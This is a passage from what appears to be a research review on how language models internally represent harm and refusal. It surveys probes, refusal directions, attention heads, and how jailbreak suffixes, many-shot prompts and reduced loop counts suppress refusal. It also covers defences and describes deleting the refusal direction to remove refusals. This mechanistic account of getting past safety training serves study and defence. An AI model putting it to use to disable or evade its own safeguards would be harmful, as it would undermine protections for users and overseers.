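Mishra and colleagues also reproduced the observation that harm readings stay high under jailbreaks. With its threshold set on plain harmless prompts, the probe flagged 79% of the jailbreak prompts and 72% of the persuasion prompts that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, while the models refused only 4.5% of them. A high harm reading on a jailbreak prompt therefore means little unless it is compared with the reading for a harmless request in the same wrapper.

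### Better detection at the start of the response

Moving Latent Guard's formula to the start of the response raised the share of harmful requests it caught to 44%. It caught more requests than the model itself refused in 12 models, and fewer in none. The median gain within a model was about 7 percentage points. The evidence mostly suggests that the formula is a more sensitive measure of the model's plan to refuse when applied there, although the model could also be recognising harm at that point and failing to act on it.

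Refusal directions at the same position caught about as many harmful prompts as Latent Guard's formula did. Training probes there on more examples of harm made them worse, and the linear probe's median result fell from 8 points above the model's refusals to 2.5 points below. If the useful information were a judgement of harm, more examples should have helped. Across all 38 readers, the ones that detected harm well were those that followed the model's own decision. Readers with a disagreement statistic of 0.25 or more beat the model's refusals, those at 0.18 or below did not clearly do so, and none fell in between.

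The harmless "murder" prompt shows how the two positions differ. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the instruction, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the start of the response, consistent with that refusal.

### Many of the "compliant" replies did not comply

Much of the apparent gain at the start of the response came from harmful prompts that were labelled as answered. The labelling rule counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. An external language model judged that only 13 of 135 such replies, from three models, gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unusual words. For example, when Qwen3-8B was asked for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, it replied that there is no credible evidence for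 the claim, and the rule counted this as an answer.

This also affects the case for transfer failure, because in some published examples of "the model recognised harm and complied", the model may have recognised harm and declined politely. Some examples are real, though. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of twelve replies that the rule counted as answers, all to harmful prompts with a high reading at the start of the response. Three or four of the replies complied outright. In one, Llama-3-8B wrote a fake news story about an imminent earthquake in Tokyo, although Latent Guard flagged the request at both positions.

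The same problem affects the clustering experiment. To decide which requests counted as accepted at the end of the instruction, Zhao and colleagues ran the models without the template tokens that follow the message. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that it mostly made the replies incoherent. With Llama-3-8B, removing the tokens increased the number of "accepted" harmful requests from 39 to 226, but the share with which the model really complied fell from 88% to 10%. The requests in that group are still harmful, so the result links the reading to harm, but it is much weaker evidence that the reading stays high when a model really complies. The incoherence also weakens the observation that models refuse less without the closing template tokens, since much of that drop came from incoherent replies.

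### Punctuation and vocabulary

The harmfulness direction can mainly reflect how requests end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found this problem in 71 of 75 training runs. In those runs, the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in scores, so anyone who knew that token could predict the score almost exactly. In the other four runs, it explained 3% to 5%, and it is unknown what the direction tracked.

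These models had only 1 billion parameters. The paper's main test prompts are all harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, so they give the direction little variation in harm to pick up, which may exaggerate the role of the last token. Some signal remained after the researchers subtracted the average score for each last token. In the 21 data recipes where the last token dominated every run, the remaining scores from two runs on the same data correlated at 0.74, but this doesn't show that the shared signal is harm.

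The refusal reading held up much better. At the start of the response, the instruction's last token explained 19% to 57% of the variation in that reading. Removing the token's effect left the link between refusal readings and refusals essentially unchanged.

Punctuation might also explain part of the original clusters. If the harmful requests a model accepts end with the same punctuation as those it refuses, their vectors at the end of the instruction could group together for that reason alone. Latent Guard's training sets may have the same problem, since their harmful and harmless requests come mostly from different collections.

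In a LessWrong report, Maruyama and Pace show that even an untrained model can appear to recognise harm. They studied 39 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. At each checkpoint, they computed difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and tested how well these directions separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones.

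The separation was already very good near the start of training, when the model's parameters are nearly random and it can't understand anything. Different words produce different vectors even in an untrained network, so a direction can separate "weapon" from "recipe" before the network has learned what either means. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, scores from early in training dropped in some categories from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum after the rewriting, so other superficial cues must have remained.

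A stricter test used harmless prompts made by replacing the harmful content of a request and keeping its sentence structure. The untrained model scored near chance on these, and scores mostly improved with training. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased to change their sentence structure, scores from early in training rose again. The fully trained model still scored well when only the content differed, so it had probably learned something about harm. A high score on ordinary test data can't show this, because the untrained model gets one too.

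The seven directions also never merged into one. The directions for violence and financial crime stayed fairly close to a general harm direction, but the one for privacy was well apart from it. A model may recognise several kinds of harm that only partly overlap, so a single score could miss some of them.

### Information the model has and information it uses

The untrained checkpoint is an extreme case of information that a probe can find but the model doesn't use, since that network did nothing with either kind of prompt. Reply inversion is better evidence of use, and the best evidence against the suspicion that the harmfulness direction only encodes punctuation or vocabulary. It's hard to see why adding a direction for "ends in a word" would change the model's answer about whether making a cake could cause harm. The experiment shows that the model can use information along this direction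 to answer questions about harm, but not that its refusals depend on the same information.

Maruyama and Pace's steering experiments bear on that decision, though only in one model. Directions from the earliest checkpoints separated the test prompts well but mostly made the fully trained model incoherent. Directions from later in pretraining had modest effects, and those from checkpoints after instruction training worked much better. So how well a direction separated prompts did not reliably predict whether the model could use it.

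Adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse far more often, sometimes on nearly every prompt. Subtracting it lowered the refusal rate only modestly from a baseline of 31%. The paper interprets this to mean that harmfulness is one input to refusal among others. If so, the model may refuse some requests for reasons this direction doesn't capture, and weakening it won't always make the model comply.

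There is more direct evidence that the model uses the signal at the start of the response. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* shifted activations along the refusal direction in one of its 1-billion-parameter models, from the last token before the reply and onward as the model wrote. As the shift went from two standard deviations below normal to two above, the share of jailbreak prompts that the model didn't refuse fell steadily from 74% to 21%, according to an automated judge. The paper didn't run a matching experiment for the harmfulness direction.

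In the retest, the best evidence that activations at the end of the instruction hold information that sentence embeddings lack comes from persuasion prompts. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe ranked these prompts better than the corresponding sentence-embedding classifier in all fifteen models, by 0.11 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mishra and colleagues call this the one clear advantage of these activations over sentence embeddings. So the models probably hold information about harm that survives persuasive framing, and Latent Guard's simple averages miss it.

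However, this probe's direction was rather different from the one used in the steering experiments, which was the difference of means. The two were nearly identical with small training sets, but with 2,000 examples per class, the cosine between them fell to 0.32, an angle of about 71 degrees. Reply inversion showed that models can use the difference of means, but it is a poor detector on disguised prompts. The probe's direction is a better detector, but Mishra and colleagues didn't test whether models use it. Steering along that direction on persuasion prompts could test this.

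### How strong a sense of "recognises"?

The word "recognises" is reasonable in a fairly weak sense. At the end of the instruction, these models hold information that correlates with harm and is mostly independent of whether that model will refuse. In the models that Zhao and colleagues steered, changing this information changed the model's answers about harm. This is enough to make transfer failure possible, at least for plainly worded requests.

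"Internal belief" suggests something stronger, a stable judgement that a request is harmful whatever its disguise. The evidence doesn't support that for the usual harmfulness direction, which performs close to chance on jailbreak wrappers and can depend heavily on punctuation. The persuasion result suggests that a better reading may exist, but even that probe detected no more harmful prompts overall than the models refused. Mishra and colleagues tested only fairly simple probes at two positions, so they could have missed a judgement spread across several tokens.

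To show that a jailbroken model recognised harm and complied, a study should compare the request's harm score with that of a harmless request in the same jailbreak wrapper, and check that the reply gave harmful help. Many reported cases rest on a high harm score and the absence of a stock refusal phrase, and some would probably fail one of these checks.

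## How does recognised harm normally turn into a refusal?

Researchers have traced parts of the process that leads from a harmful word to a refusal, mostly in open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They haven't yet connected these parts into one circuit, but the findings give a rough order of events.

### From the harmful word to the template

The bomb-and-cake experiment also shows in which layers the first stage happens. When Hu and colleagues repeated it on 40 pairs of prompts, the further a token came after the harmful word, the deeper the layer at which copying its vector caused refusals. Copying the question mark's vector, for example, had almost no effect in the early layers but suddenly caused refusals in the middle ones.

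Causal attention explains this. In the early layers, the question mark's vector holds little besides the question mark, so the bomb and cake versions are nearly the same and swapping them changes nothing. The swap starts to have an effect at roughly the layer by which information about the bomb has reached that vector.

The effect was weaker at later tokens, so Hu and colleagues argue that detectors reading only the last position miss the strongest signal. But the effect could weaken at later tokens even if the signal doesn't. A patched question mark can influence every token after it, while a patched template token has fewer tokens left to influence, and the response start can still attend to the unpatched cake tokens.

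Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested the template tokens as a group in six Gemma, Llama and Mistral chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length. For each attention head, they then summed the attention from the start of the response to the instruction and, separately, to the template. On harmful requests, some heads shifted a good deal of attention from the instruction to the template. This would fit with those heads reading a judgement that earlier layers have already copied to the template tokens, rather than reading the instruction directly.

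They also patched in the opposite direction to Hu and colleagues, copying activations from a harmless request into a harmful one:

effect = P(model complies, with patch) − P(model complies, without patch)

Patching the template tokens raised the probability of compliance more than patching the instruction did. Leong and colleagues call this *template-anchored safety*. They suspect that safety training has taught models a shortcut that makes refusal rely too heavily on the summary at the template tokens.

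The architecture guarantees part of this result, because the paper's template region includes the position where the response starts, and any decision about the first word has to pass through that position. The attention shift is independent evidence, but attention weights don't show what a head copies, and the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections.

Hu and colleagues found their strongest effect at the end of the instruction, and Leong and colleagues found theirs in the template, but the two results are compatible. One harmful vector at the question mark can start a refusal because every template token can attend to it. Replacing all the template vectors with harmless ones removes the information about harm that the start of the response would have drawn from them. The simplest account that fits both results is that information about harm collects around the end of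 the instruction, and attention then copies it into the template.

### A gate and its amplifiers

Language models can detect the same sensitive topic and still respond to it differently. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked open models about subjects that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In four of the models, a probe distinguished sensitive questions from ordinary ones with 94% to 99% accuracy, even in categories left out of the probe's training. Yet some of the models replied with propaganda, while others evaded the question or answered it accurately.

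The probe had to be tested on categories left out of its training. It scored 100% on the prompts it had trained on, but so did a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, because 48 prompts in a 4,096-dimensional space are easy to separate however they are labelled. Frank describes a three-stage process in which the model detects a concept, *routes* it to a way of responding, and produces the output.

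A follow-up, Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026), looked for the attention heads that do the routing in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The study used 120 pairs of prompts per model, each matching a sensitive prompt with an ordinary one of similar form. In Qwen, a signal that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt appears at layers 15 and 16. At layer 17, one head, which Frank calls the *gate*, attends to the sensitive word and writes a small signal of its own. Heads in layers 22 and 23, the *amplifiers*, then strengthen the push towards refusal. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, which fits the shift of attention that Leong and colleagues saw.

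The obvious way to find such heads is to measure how much each one's output raises the scores of refusing words. By that measure, the gate ranks only 292nd of Qwen's 1,152 heads and contributes less than 1%. If the gate matters, it does so through its effect on later layers.

Frank therefore took ten candidate heads and swapped their activations between the two prompts of a pair. The outcome measure was how improbable the model found the start of the answer it would give to the ordinary prompt. Write ℓ(sensitive) and ℓ(ordinary) for that answer's average negative log-probability per token under each prompt, and G for the gap between them. Then:

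necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, head's activation from ordinary)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(ordinary, head's activation from sensitive) − ℓ(ordinary)] / G

Suppose ℓ is 3.0 under the sensitive prompt and 1.0 under the ordinary one, a gap of 2.0. If swapping one head lowers ℓ from 3.0 to 2.9, that head's necessity is 5% of the gap. If the reverse swap raises ℓ from 1.0 to 1.02, its sufficiency is 1%. A gate should score above zero on both measures, while an amplifier should score above zero on necessity but close to zero on sufficiency, because an ordinary prompt gives it little to amplify.

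In the last test, a *knockout*, Frank set the gate's output to zero and checked whether selected later heads then pushed the model less towards words of refusal.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by the knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13 | 8.5% | 1.3% | 2 of 3 |

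These effects are small but, at least in Qwen, they aren't noise. Frank randomised the signs of the effects 10,000 times, and the gate's actual combined score was higher than in all of the randomised versions. All three gates sit at roughly 40% to 50% of the model's depth, where Mishra and colleagues found that readings at the start of the response begin to follow the decision.

The knockout results are weaker than the last column suggests. In a check on 20 pairs, removing Qwen's gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average, and by 7.7% in one case. In Phi, the head Frank identifies as the top amplifier contributed more towards refusal after the knockout, so other parts of the network may partly compensate for a missing gate.

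Another limitation of the Qwen results is that they come from political prompts. Qwen refused only nine of 120 such prompts outright, so the measurements mostly show it leaning towards refusal without actually refusing. Frank's earlier paper found that the directions for political sensitivity and for harmful requests were nearly perpendicular in models from three labs, so the gate for political topics may not be the one for harmful requests. The Phi and Gemma results are more relevant here because Frank tested those models on harmful requests.

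The effects on what the models wrote were weaker still for any single head. Frank intervened on different groups of heads in Phi, and human raters labelled 33 replies to harmful requests in each condition:

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
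| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

So the gate doesn't simply turn refusal on or off, and Frank doesn't claim that it does. In Phi, ten heads spread over several layers control most refusals, although the experiment didn't compare them with ten random heads. In Gemma, even intervening on all the groups of heads Frank had identified only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. Internal measurements in Gemma show that the gate affects later heads, but nobody has shown that Gemma's refusals depend on the gate.

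### Why removing one head does nothing

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) looked for a compact refusal circuit by disabling attention heads and didn't find one. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tested has 28 layers with 12 heads each, and disabling each of the 336 heads in turn never lowered the refusal rate. Disabling the attention of an entire middle layer left it at 100% too. Disabling the first layer's attention, or all attention at once, did end the refusals, but only because the model then wrote gibberish. In a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, disabling any single component also failed to remove refusal selectively. Kwon concludes that refusal is distributed and redundant, but leaves open the possibility of a compact mechanism among MLP neurons or in finer-grained features, which the study didn't test.

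Kwon's finding agrees with Frank's about behaviour, since removing Phi's gate left 32 refusals out of 33. The findings seem to conflict because Kwon and Frank measured different things. Suppose a model refuses whenever its pushes towards refusal add up to more than zero, and on a typical harmful request they add up to 5. Removing a head that contributes 0.1 leaves 4.9, so the model still refuses every time. The refusal rate, which Kwon measured, would not change, but Frank's continuous measure would show a 2% effect.

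Kwon also removed single heads and whole layers, but did not remove a chosen group of heads from several layers, the only intervention that had a large effect in Phi. The null result is therefore compatible with a gate and amplifiers, but it does show that refusal in that Qwen model doesn't depend on any single head.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many components build the refusal direction in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters, counting each layer's attention and MLP as separate components. Removing the refusal direction from the outputs of 28% to 48% of the earlier components had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the whole residual stream.

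In Gemma and Phi, doing the same to all the other components had almost no effect. In Qwen3-4B it achieved 35% of the full effect, so the other components provide more of a backup in that model. Siu and colleagues also note that later components can compensate for a missing one, which would hide the role of a single head in a test like Kwon's. The two sets of findings are compatible, although Siu and colleagues call refusal sparse and Kwon calls it distributed. In Phi, the set contains 11 of 29 components, which is far more than one head but well short of all of them.

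Siu and colleagues studied the same two models as Frank, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The results overlap in Phi, where Siu and colleagues' set includes attention from only two layers, one of which is layer 13, where Frank found the gate. They don't overlap in Gemma. Siu and colleagues measured Gemma's refusal direction on entry to layer 13, so the components that built it come earlier, while Frank's gate is in layer 13 itself. If both papers number the layers in the same way, Gemma's gate can use or strengthen that direction but can't have created it. Frank likewise says the work doesn't locate where the refusal direction comes from.

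In a third count, Reblitz-Richardson measured which attention heads in OLMo-3 write the refusal signal into a template token. The top head accounted for 12% of the refusal-specific writing, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of everything written to that token that bears on the decision. None of the top ten heads simply copied a harm signal from the instruction to the template, so the step from harm to refusal seems to involve more than moving one number.

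### A narrow channel that post-training builds

The template token that Reblitz-Richardson examined comes just before the header that opens the assistant's turn. The estimate that activations there vary along only 8 to 15 dimensions uses the *participation ratio*. With λᵢ for the variance along each independent axis, it is:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The ratio is 10 if ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one axis has nearly all the variance. It was 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B (an open reasoning model from OpenAI) and 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B.

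Such low numbers make sense because the vector at a fixed token can vary only through what attention brings in. Heads at later positions can still attend to the instruction directly, so the model's information about a request doesn't all have to pass through 15 dimensions. But the low numbers do mean that a model could represent a lot about a request at the instruction and pass on very little of it.

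OLMo-3's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also examine when the pieces appear. The moral content came first. After 1,000 steps of *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, three directions that separate moral from neutral text were already close to their orientation at the end of that phase. Their cosine similarity with that orientation was 0.87 and later rose to 0.999. Later training to follow instructions rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and they then stayed in place.

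Most of the refusal direction comes from *post-training*, the phase after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A direction computed in the pretrained model from the same kinds of prompts has a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction, an angle of about 81 degrees. The cosine is about twice that of a matched random comparison, so pretraining leaves a weak precursor, but it stayed flat over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints examined.

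This helps explain why people can remove refusal with little effect on a model's moral judgement. Deleting the refusal direction from OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its accuracy at moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%. The starting refusal rate was low because OLMo-3 seldom refuses requests like those in this test, where the harm lies in the user's intention.

### How much of what the model knows affects refusal

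The earlier comparison of refusal with moral judgement in OLMo-3 used swaps between matched requests, one acceptable and one not. Reblitz-Richardson first swapped everything at the template token, then swapped only 1, 3, 8 or 16 moral directions and measured what share of the full effect remained.

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
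|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping 16 directions instead of 3 raised the effect on judgement to two thirds of the full effect but did not increase the effect on refusal. Swapping only one harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal.

OLMo-3 is the only model in which the test gave this result, and the sample was small. The confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so it includes zero. The levelling-off is better supported, since it appeared in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect on refusal, the other two thirds comes from something nobody has identified.

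Refusal and moral judgement are entangled in Llama-3.1-8B in a way they aren't in OLMo-3. Deleting the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy at moral judgements from 75% to 60%. At layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, 19 pairs were too few to decide, and the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational.

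Llama also seems to settle on refusal at an earlier layer than OLMo-3. Swapping in activations from an acceptable request at layers below 15 reduced the push towards refusal, but doing so at layer 16 did not reliably reduce it. In OLMo-3, the corresponding swap still worked at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured the decision. In Llama, then, evidence that a request is harmless has to be present by about the middle of the network to prevent a refusal.

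These differences matter for anyone who uses a probe to decide whether a model "recognised" harm. A probe trained on broad moral content might pick up much of what refusal depends on in Llama, but in a model like OLMo-3 it could give a high reading for something that barely affects refusal.

### A harm signal that fades before the output

A multilingual model gives a clearer case of harm information that fails to reach the output. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and major Indian languages. Multilingual models answer harmful requests more often in languages with less training data. Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means most of its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. It writes out its reasoning before it answers.

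At layer 11, in the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for English and the five Indian languages tested are similar, with an average cosine of 0.90. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal comes later, is much larger and is nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction.

Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 and followed its effect through a single pass of the model by reading each layer's activations as if they were the last layer's. At layer 10, the addition made refusing words about five times as probable. By layer 14 the factor had fallen below two, and at the output, layer 18, refusing words were less probable than without the addition. A harm signal that appears in the middle layers can disappear before the model chooses its next word.

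But adding the same direction again at every token the model wrote made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of equal length made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful ones. Adding the original direction worked best in layers 5 to 10 and was much less effective after layer 11.

So the harmfulness direction does influence refusal in Sarvam-30B, but the refusal builds up as the model writes. This may depend on the written reasoning, since adding the direction at every step could change what the model writes about the request, and that text could then lead to a refusal. Even without this addition, refusing words had a log-probability of about −38 at the point where Kompella and Mahajan checked the output, so the model was almost certain not to produce one next. The single-pass test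 may therefore be weak evidence about models that refuse in their first few words, and Kompella and Mahajan accept that their account may not hold for models without a reasoning trace.

They also found that, in the last layer, the experts make refusal more likely and the attention heads make it less likely. Halving the output of that attention made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 1 of 35 harmless ones, with little damage to its general language ability. Editing the individual heads that seemed responsible had no effect, much as in Kwon's experiment. They found a similar pair of opposing components late in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. Whether a harm signal leads to refusal in these models thus depends partly on how strongly other parts of the network suppress refusal.

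Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages isn't a failure to detect harm. The best support for this is that the experts most associated with harm diverge by language in the late layers. At layer 11, five to seven of the top ten in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language, but at layer 18 at most two were. However, the harmfulness direction was at least 1.5 times as long in English as in any other language, and a probe detected harm in English about 7 percentage points more accurately, so weaker recognition could explain some of the gap too.

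### When the model stops computing too soon

A *recurrent-depth* language model runs the same block of layers several times, feeding the output back in as input. With h for the model's internal state, x for the text and f for the block, each pass, or *loop*, computes:

h(next) = f(h, x)

Whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops, and fewer loops cost less. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, tested what this does to safety. No jailbreak is involved. The requests and the model's weights stay the same, and only the amount of computation changes. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model trained with four loops, they found:

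| Loops | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests given real help | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 87.3% | 3.8% | 77.5% |

The performance of a probe on the internal state barely changed over the same range. It ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 96.7% of the time after one loop and 98.6% of the time after four.

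Azizi and colleagues then tested whether the missing piece was the refusal direction. In the related Ouro-1.4B, deleting that direction at full depth lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 13%. In the Thinking version, adding it after a single loop raised the *refusal gap* (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones) from −17 to +22 percentage points. They added the same vector to every request, so the vector alone couldn't have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The model must already have had some usable information about harm after one loop, although the gap stayed far below the 83 points it reaches at full depth.

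The one-loop results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking are hard to interpret because Azizi and colleagues scored only coherent replies, and just 98 of the 260 replies to harmful requests qualified. The model had also lost most of its ability at maths, so more than refusal was impaired. The larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is a better test because 96% of its replies to harmful requests were still coherent after one loop. At that depth it gave real help with 34.4% of harmful requests, up from 3.5% at full depth.

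The probe's high score after one loop may reflect vocabulary more than harm, as it did in Maruyama and Pace's earliest checkpoints. Comparing two loops with four mostly avoids this problem. With two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its four-loop accuracy at maths, and nearly all its replies were coherent, but it helped with harmful requests about five times as often as it did with four.

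## Where is the signal lost when a jailbreak prompt succeeds?

A jailbreak prompt changes only the input text, unlike a cut in the number of loops. Researchers have proposed two ways the added text could stop a model from refusing a request it recognises as harmful. The model may attend less to the harmful words as it starts its response, or certain attention heads may stop promoting refusal while others continue to do so. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

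### How added text takes attention from the harmful words

A head's attention weights at any one position add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. The head first gives each token a score, and a function called *softmax* then turns the scores s into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose an attention head at the start of the response gives the harmful word in a request a score of 4 and gives n other tokens a score of 0. The harmful word's attention weight is then e⁴/(e⁴ + n), where e⁴ is about 54.6. With 20 other tokens, the weight is 54.6/74.6, or about 0.73. With 200 other tokens, it is 54.6/254.6, or about 0.21.

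If the vector on the harmful word holds a harm signal of 10 in both prompts, the head copies 7.3 to the start of the response in the short prompt and 2.1 in the long one. A model that refuses only when the signal there is at least 5 would refuse the short prompt and answer the long one.

A short addition can have the same effect if it scores highly. Adding a single token with a score of 6 to the prompt with 20 other tokens lowers the harmful word's weight from 0.73 to 0.11, because e⁶ is about 403. This is a larger drop than the one caused by 180 extra neutral tokens.

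### Attention slipping

Most measurements of this effect use *adversarial suffixes*, strings of apparent gibberish that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a harmful request. In their 2024 study of the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues appended one such suffix to 128 harmful instructions that a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model normally refused. At the last position before the reply, the suffix reduced the refusal direction from a high level to about the level of harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left it high, so the added length doesn't explain the drop.

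When an adversarial suffix was added to the prompt, the eight attention heads that contribute most to refusal attended to the suffix instead of the instruction, and they contributed less to refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one suffix on one small model, and said it wasn't a full explanation.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for the same shift in four models from different developers, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added up the attention that the last position pays to the harmful request and computed a ratio for every head:

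attention ratio = attention to the request with the jailbreak text / attention to the request without it

For 100 harmful requests, the median ratio over all heads and layers in Gemma 2 fell from about 0.8 with the suffix at the start of the automated search to about 0.3 with the suffix at the end. It also fell in the other three models. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout the search, so its length might explain why the ratio started below 1 but not why it kept falling.

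The team also tested automatically refined prompts that surround the request with other text, and *many-shot* prompts, which put a long series of example exchanges before the request. They replaced varying amounts of the jailbreak text with the letter "x" to get a range from failure to success. The more jailbreak text they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

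This correlation uses attention weights alone and covers every head in the model, including the many that probably have nothing to do with refusal. There is better evidence that the harm remains detectable at the harmful words themselves. Causal attention prevents appended text from changing how the model represents those words, and Hu, Wang and colleagues, who ran the bomb-and-cake experiment, report that refusal-related activity at earlier positions often persists when a suffix suppresses it at the last position.

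### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured what attention copies, mainly in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Write y for everything that attention adds to the response start at one layer, and c for the part of y that comes from one stretch of text. The *dominance* of that text is:

dominance = (c · y) / (y · y)

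Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1) and the request contributes (0, 1), so that y is (4, 2) and y · y is 20. The suffix's dominance score is 18/20, or 0.9, and the request's is 2/20, or 0.1. The scores for all the text add up to 1.

Across 30 harmful requests, the adversarial suffixes' dominance, averaged over the upper half of the layers, was more than 1.5 times that of other kinds of appended text. In one example, the contribution of a request about building a bomb started to fade after layer 7 and gradually vanished. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this *hijacking*. The comparison texts included handwritten jailbreak instructions, so hijacking this strong may be peculiar to suffixes found by automated search.

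Among 350 suffixes, those that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest. The same trend appeared among only the attempts that the model refused, so a suffix can dominate the start of the response and still fail.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether information flowing from the suffix to the template tokens causes the jailbreak. They took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens in every layer, and the attacks consistently failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other positions, such as the opening words of the reply, stopped the attacks only occasionally. When the team forced the reply to begin with "Sure", blocking attention to the template tokens still stopped almost every attack, so the suffix does more than supply an agreeable first word.

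The second experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. The team took what attention had added to the template tokens in the successful attack and copied it into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So for these suffixes, what attention adds to the template tokens largely determines whether an attack succeeds.

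The blocking experiment can't separate two possible explanations for why the model refuses when the suffix is blocked. The model may refuse because it is attending to the harmful words again. In the worked example, blocking the token with a score of 6 raises the harmful word's weight from 0.11 back to 0.73, because softmax shares the freed attention among the remaining tokens. Or the model may refuse because blocking the suffix also removes whatever the suffix was contributing, which could include a push towards compliance.

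### Two opposite defences

If attacks succeed by drawing attention away from harm, changing the attention should stop them. Hu, Chen and Ho tried *attention sharpening*, which divides all the attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the scores, which raises the harmful word's weight from 0.21 to 0.94 in the example with 200 neutral tokens. On a collection of jailbreaks that had all succeeded before, sharpening cut the success rate to an average of 51% across the four models, and to 28% in Gemma 2.

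Sharpening doesn't always favour the harmful word, though. In the example with a competing token that scores 6, doubling the scores lowers the harmful word's weight from 0.11 to 0.02. Hu, Chen and Ho recognise this possibility and suggest that the model may then fail to register what the user wants, so the attack fails even though the model still doesn't refuse.

Ben-Tov and colleagues did almost the reverse. They identified the 1% of connections from the user's message to the template tokens that carried the most attention, and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. On a test set where about 60% of attacks had succeeded, the success rate fell to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on general benchmarks dropped by about two points or less.

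One defence strengthens an attention head's strongest connections and the other weakens them, yet both stop many attacks, so a lower attack success rate is poor evidence about how the attacks work. It would help to know how often each defence restored an actual refusal.

Jailbreaks also succeed on models without an attention mechanism. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information from token to token in a running internal state. Three kinds of jailbreak, including role-play and fictional framing, succeeded between 81.5% and 98% of the time. A running state could also lose information about harm over a long prompt, but attention wouldn't be the cause.

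### Heads that fall silent and heads that don't

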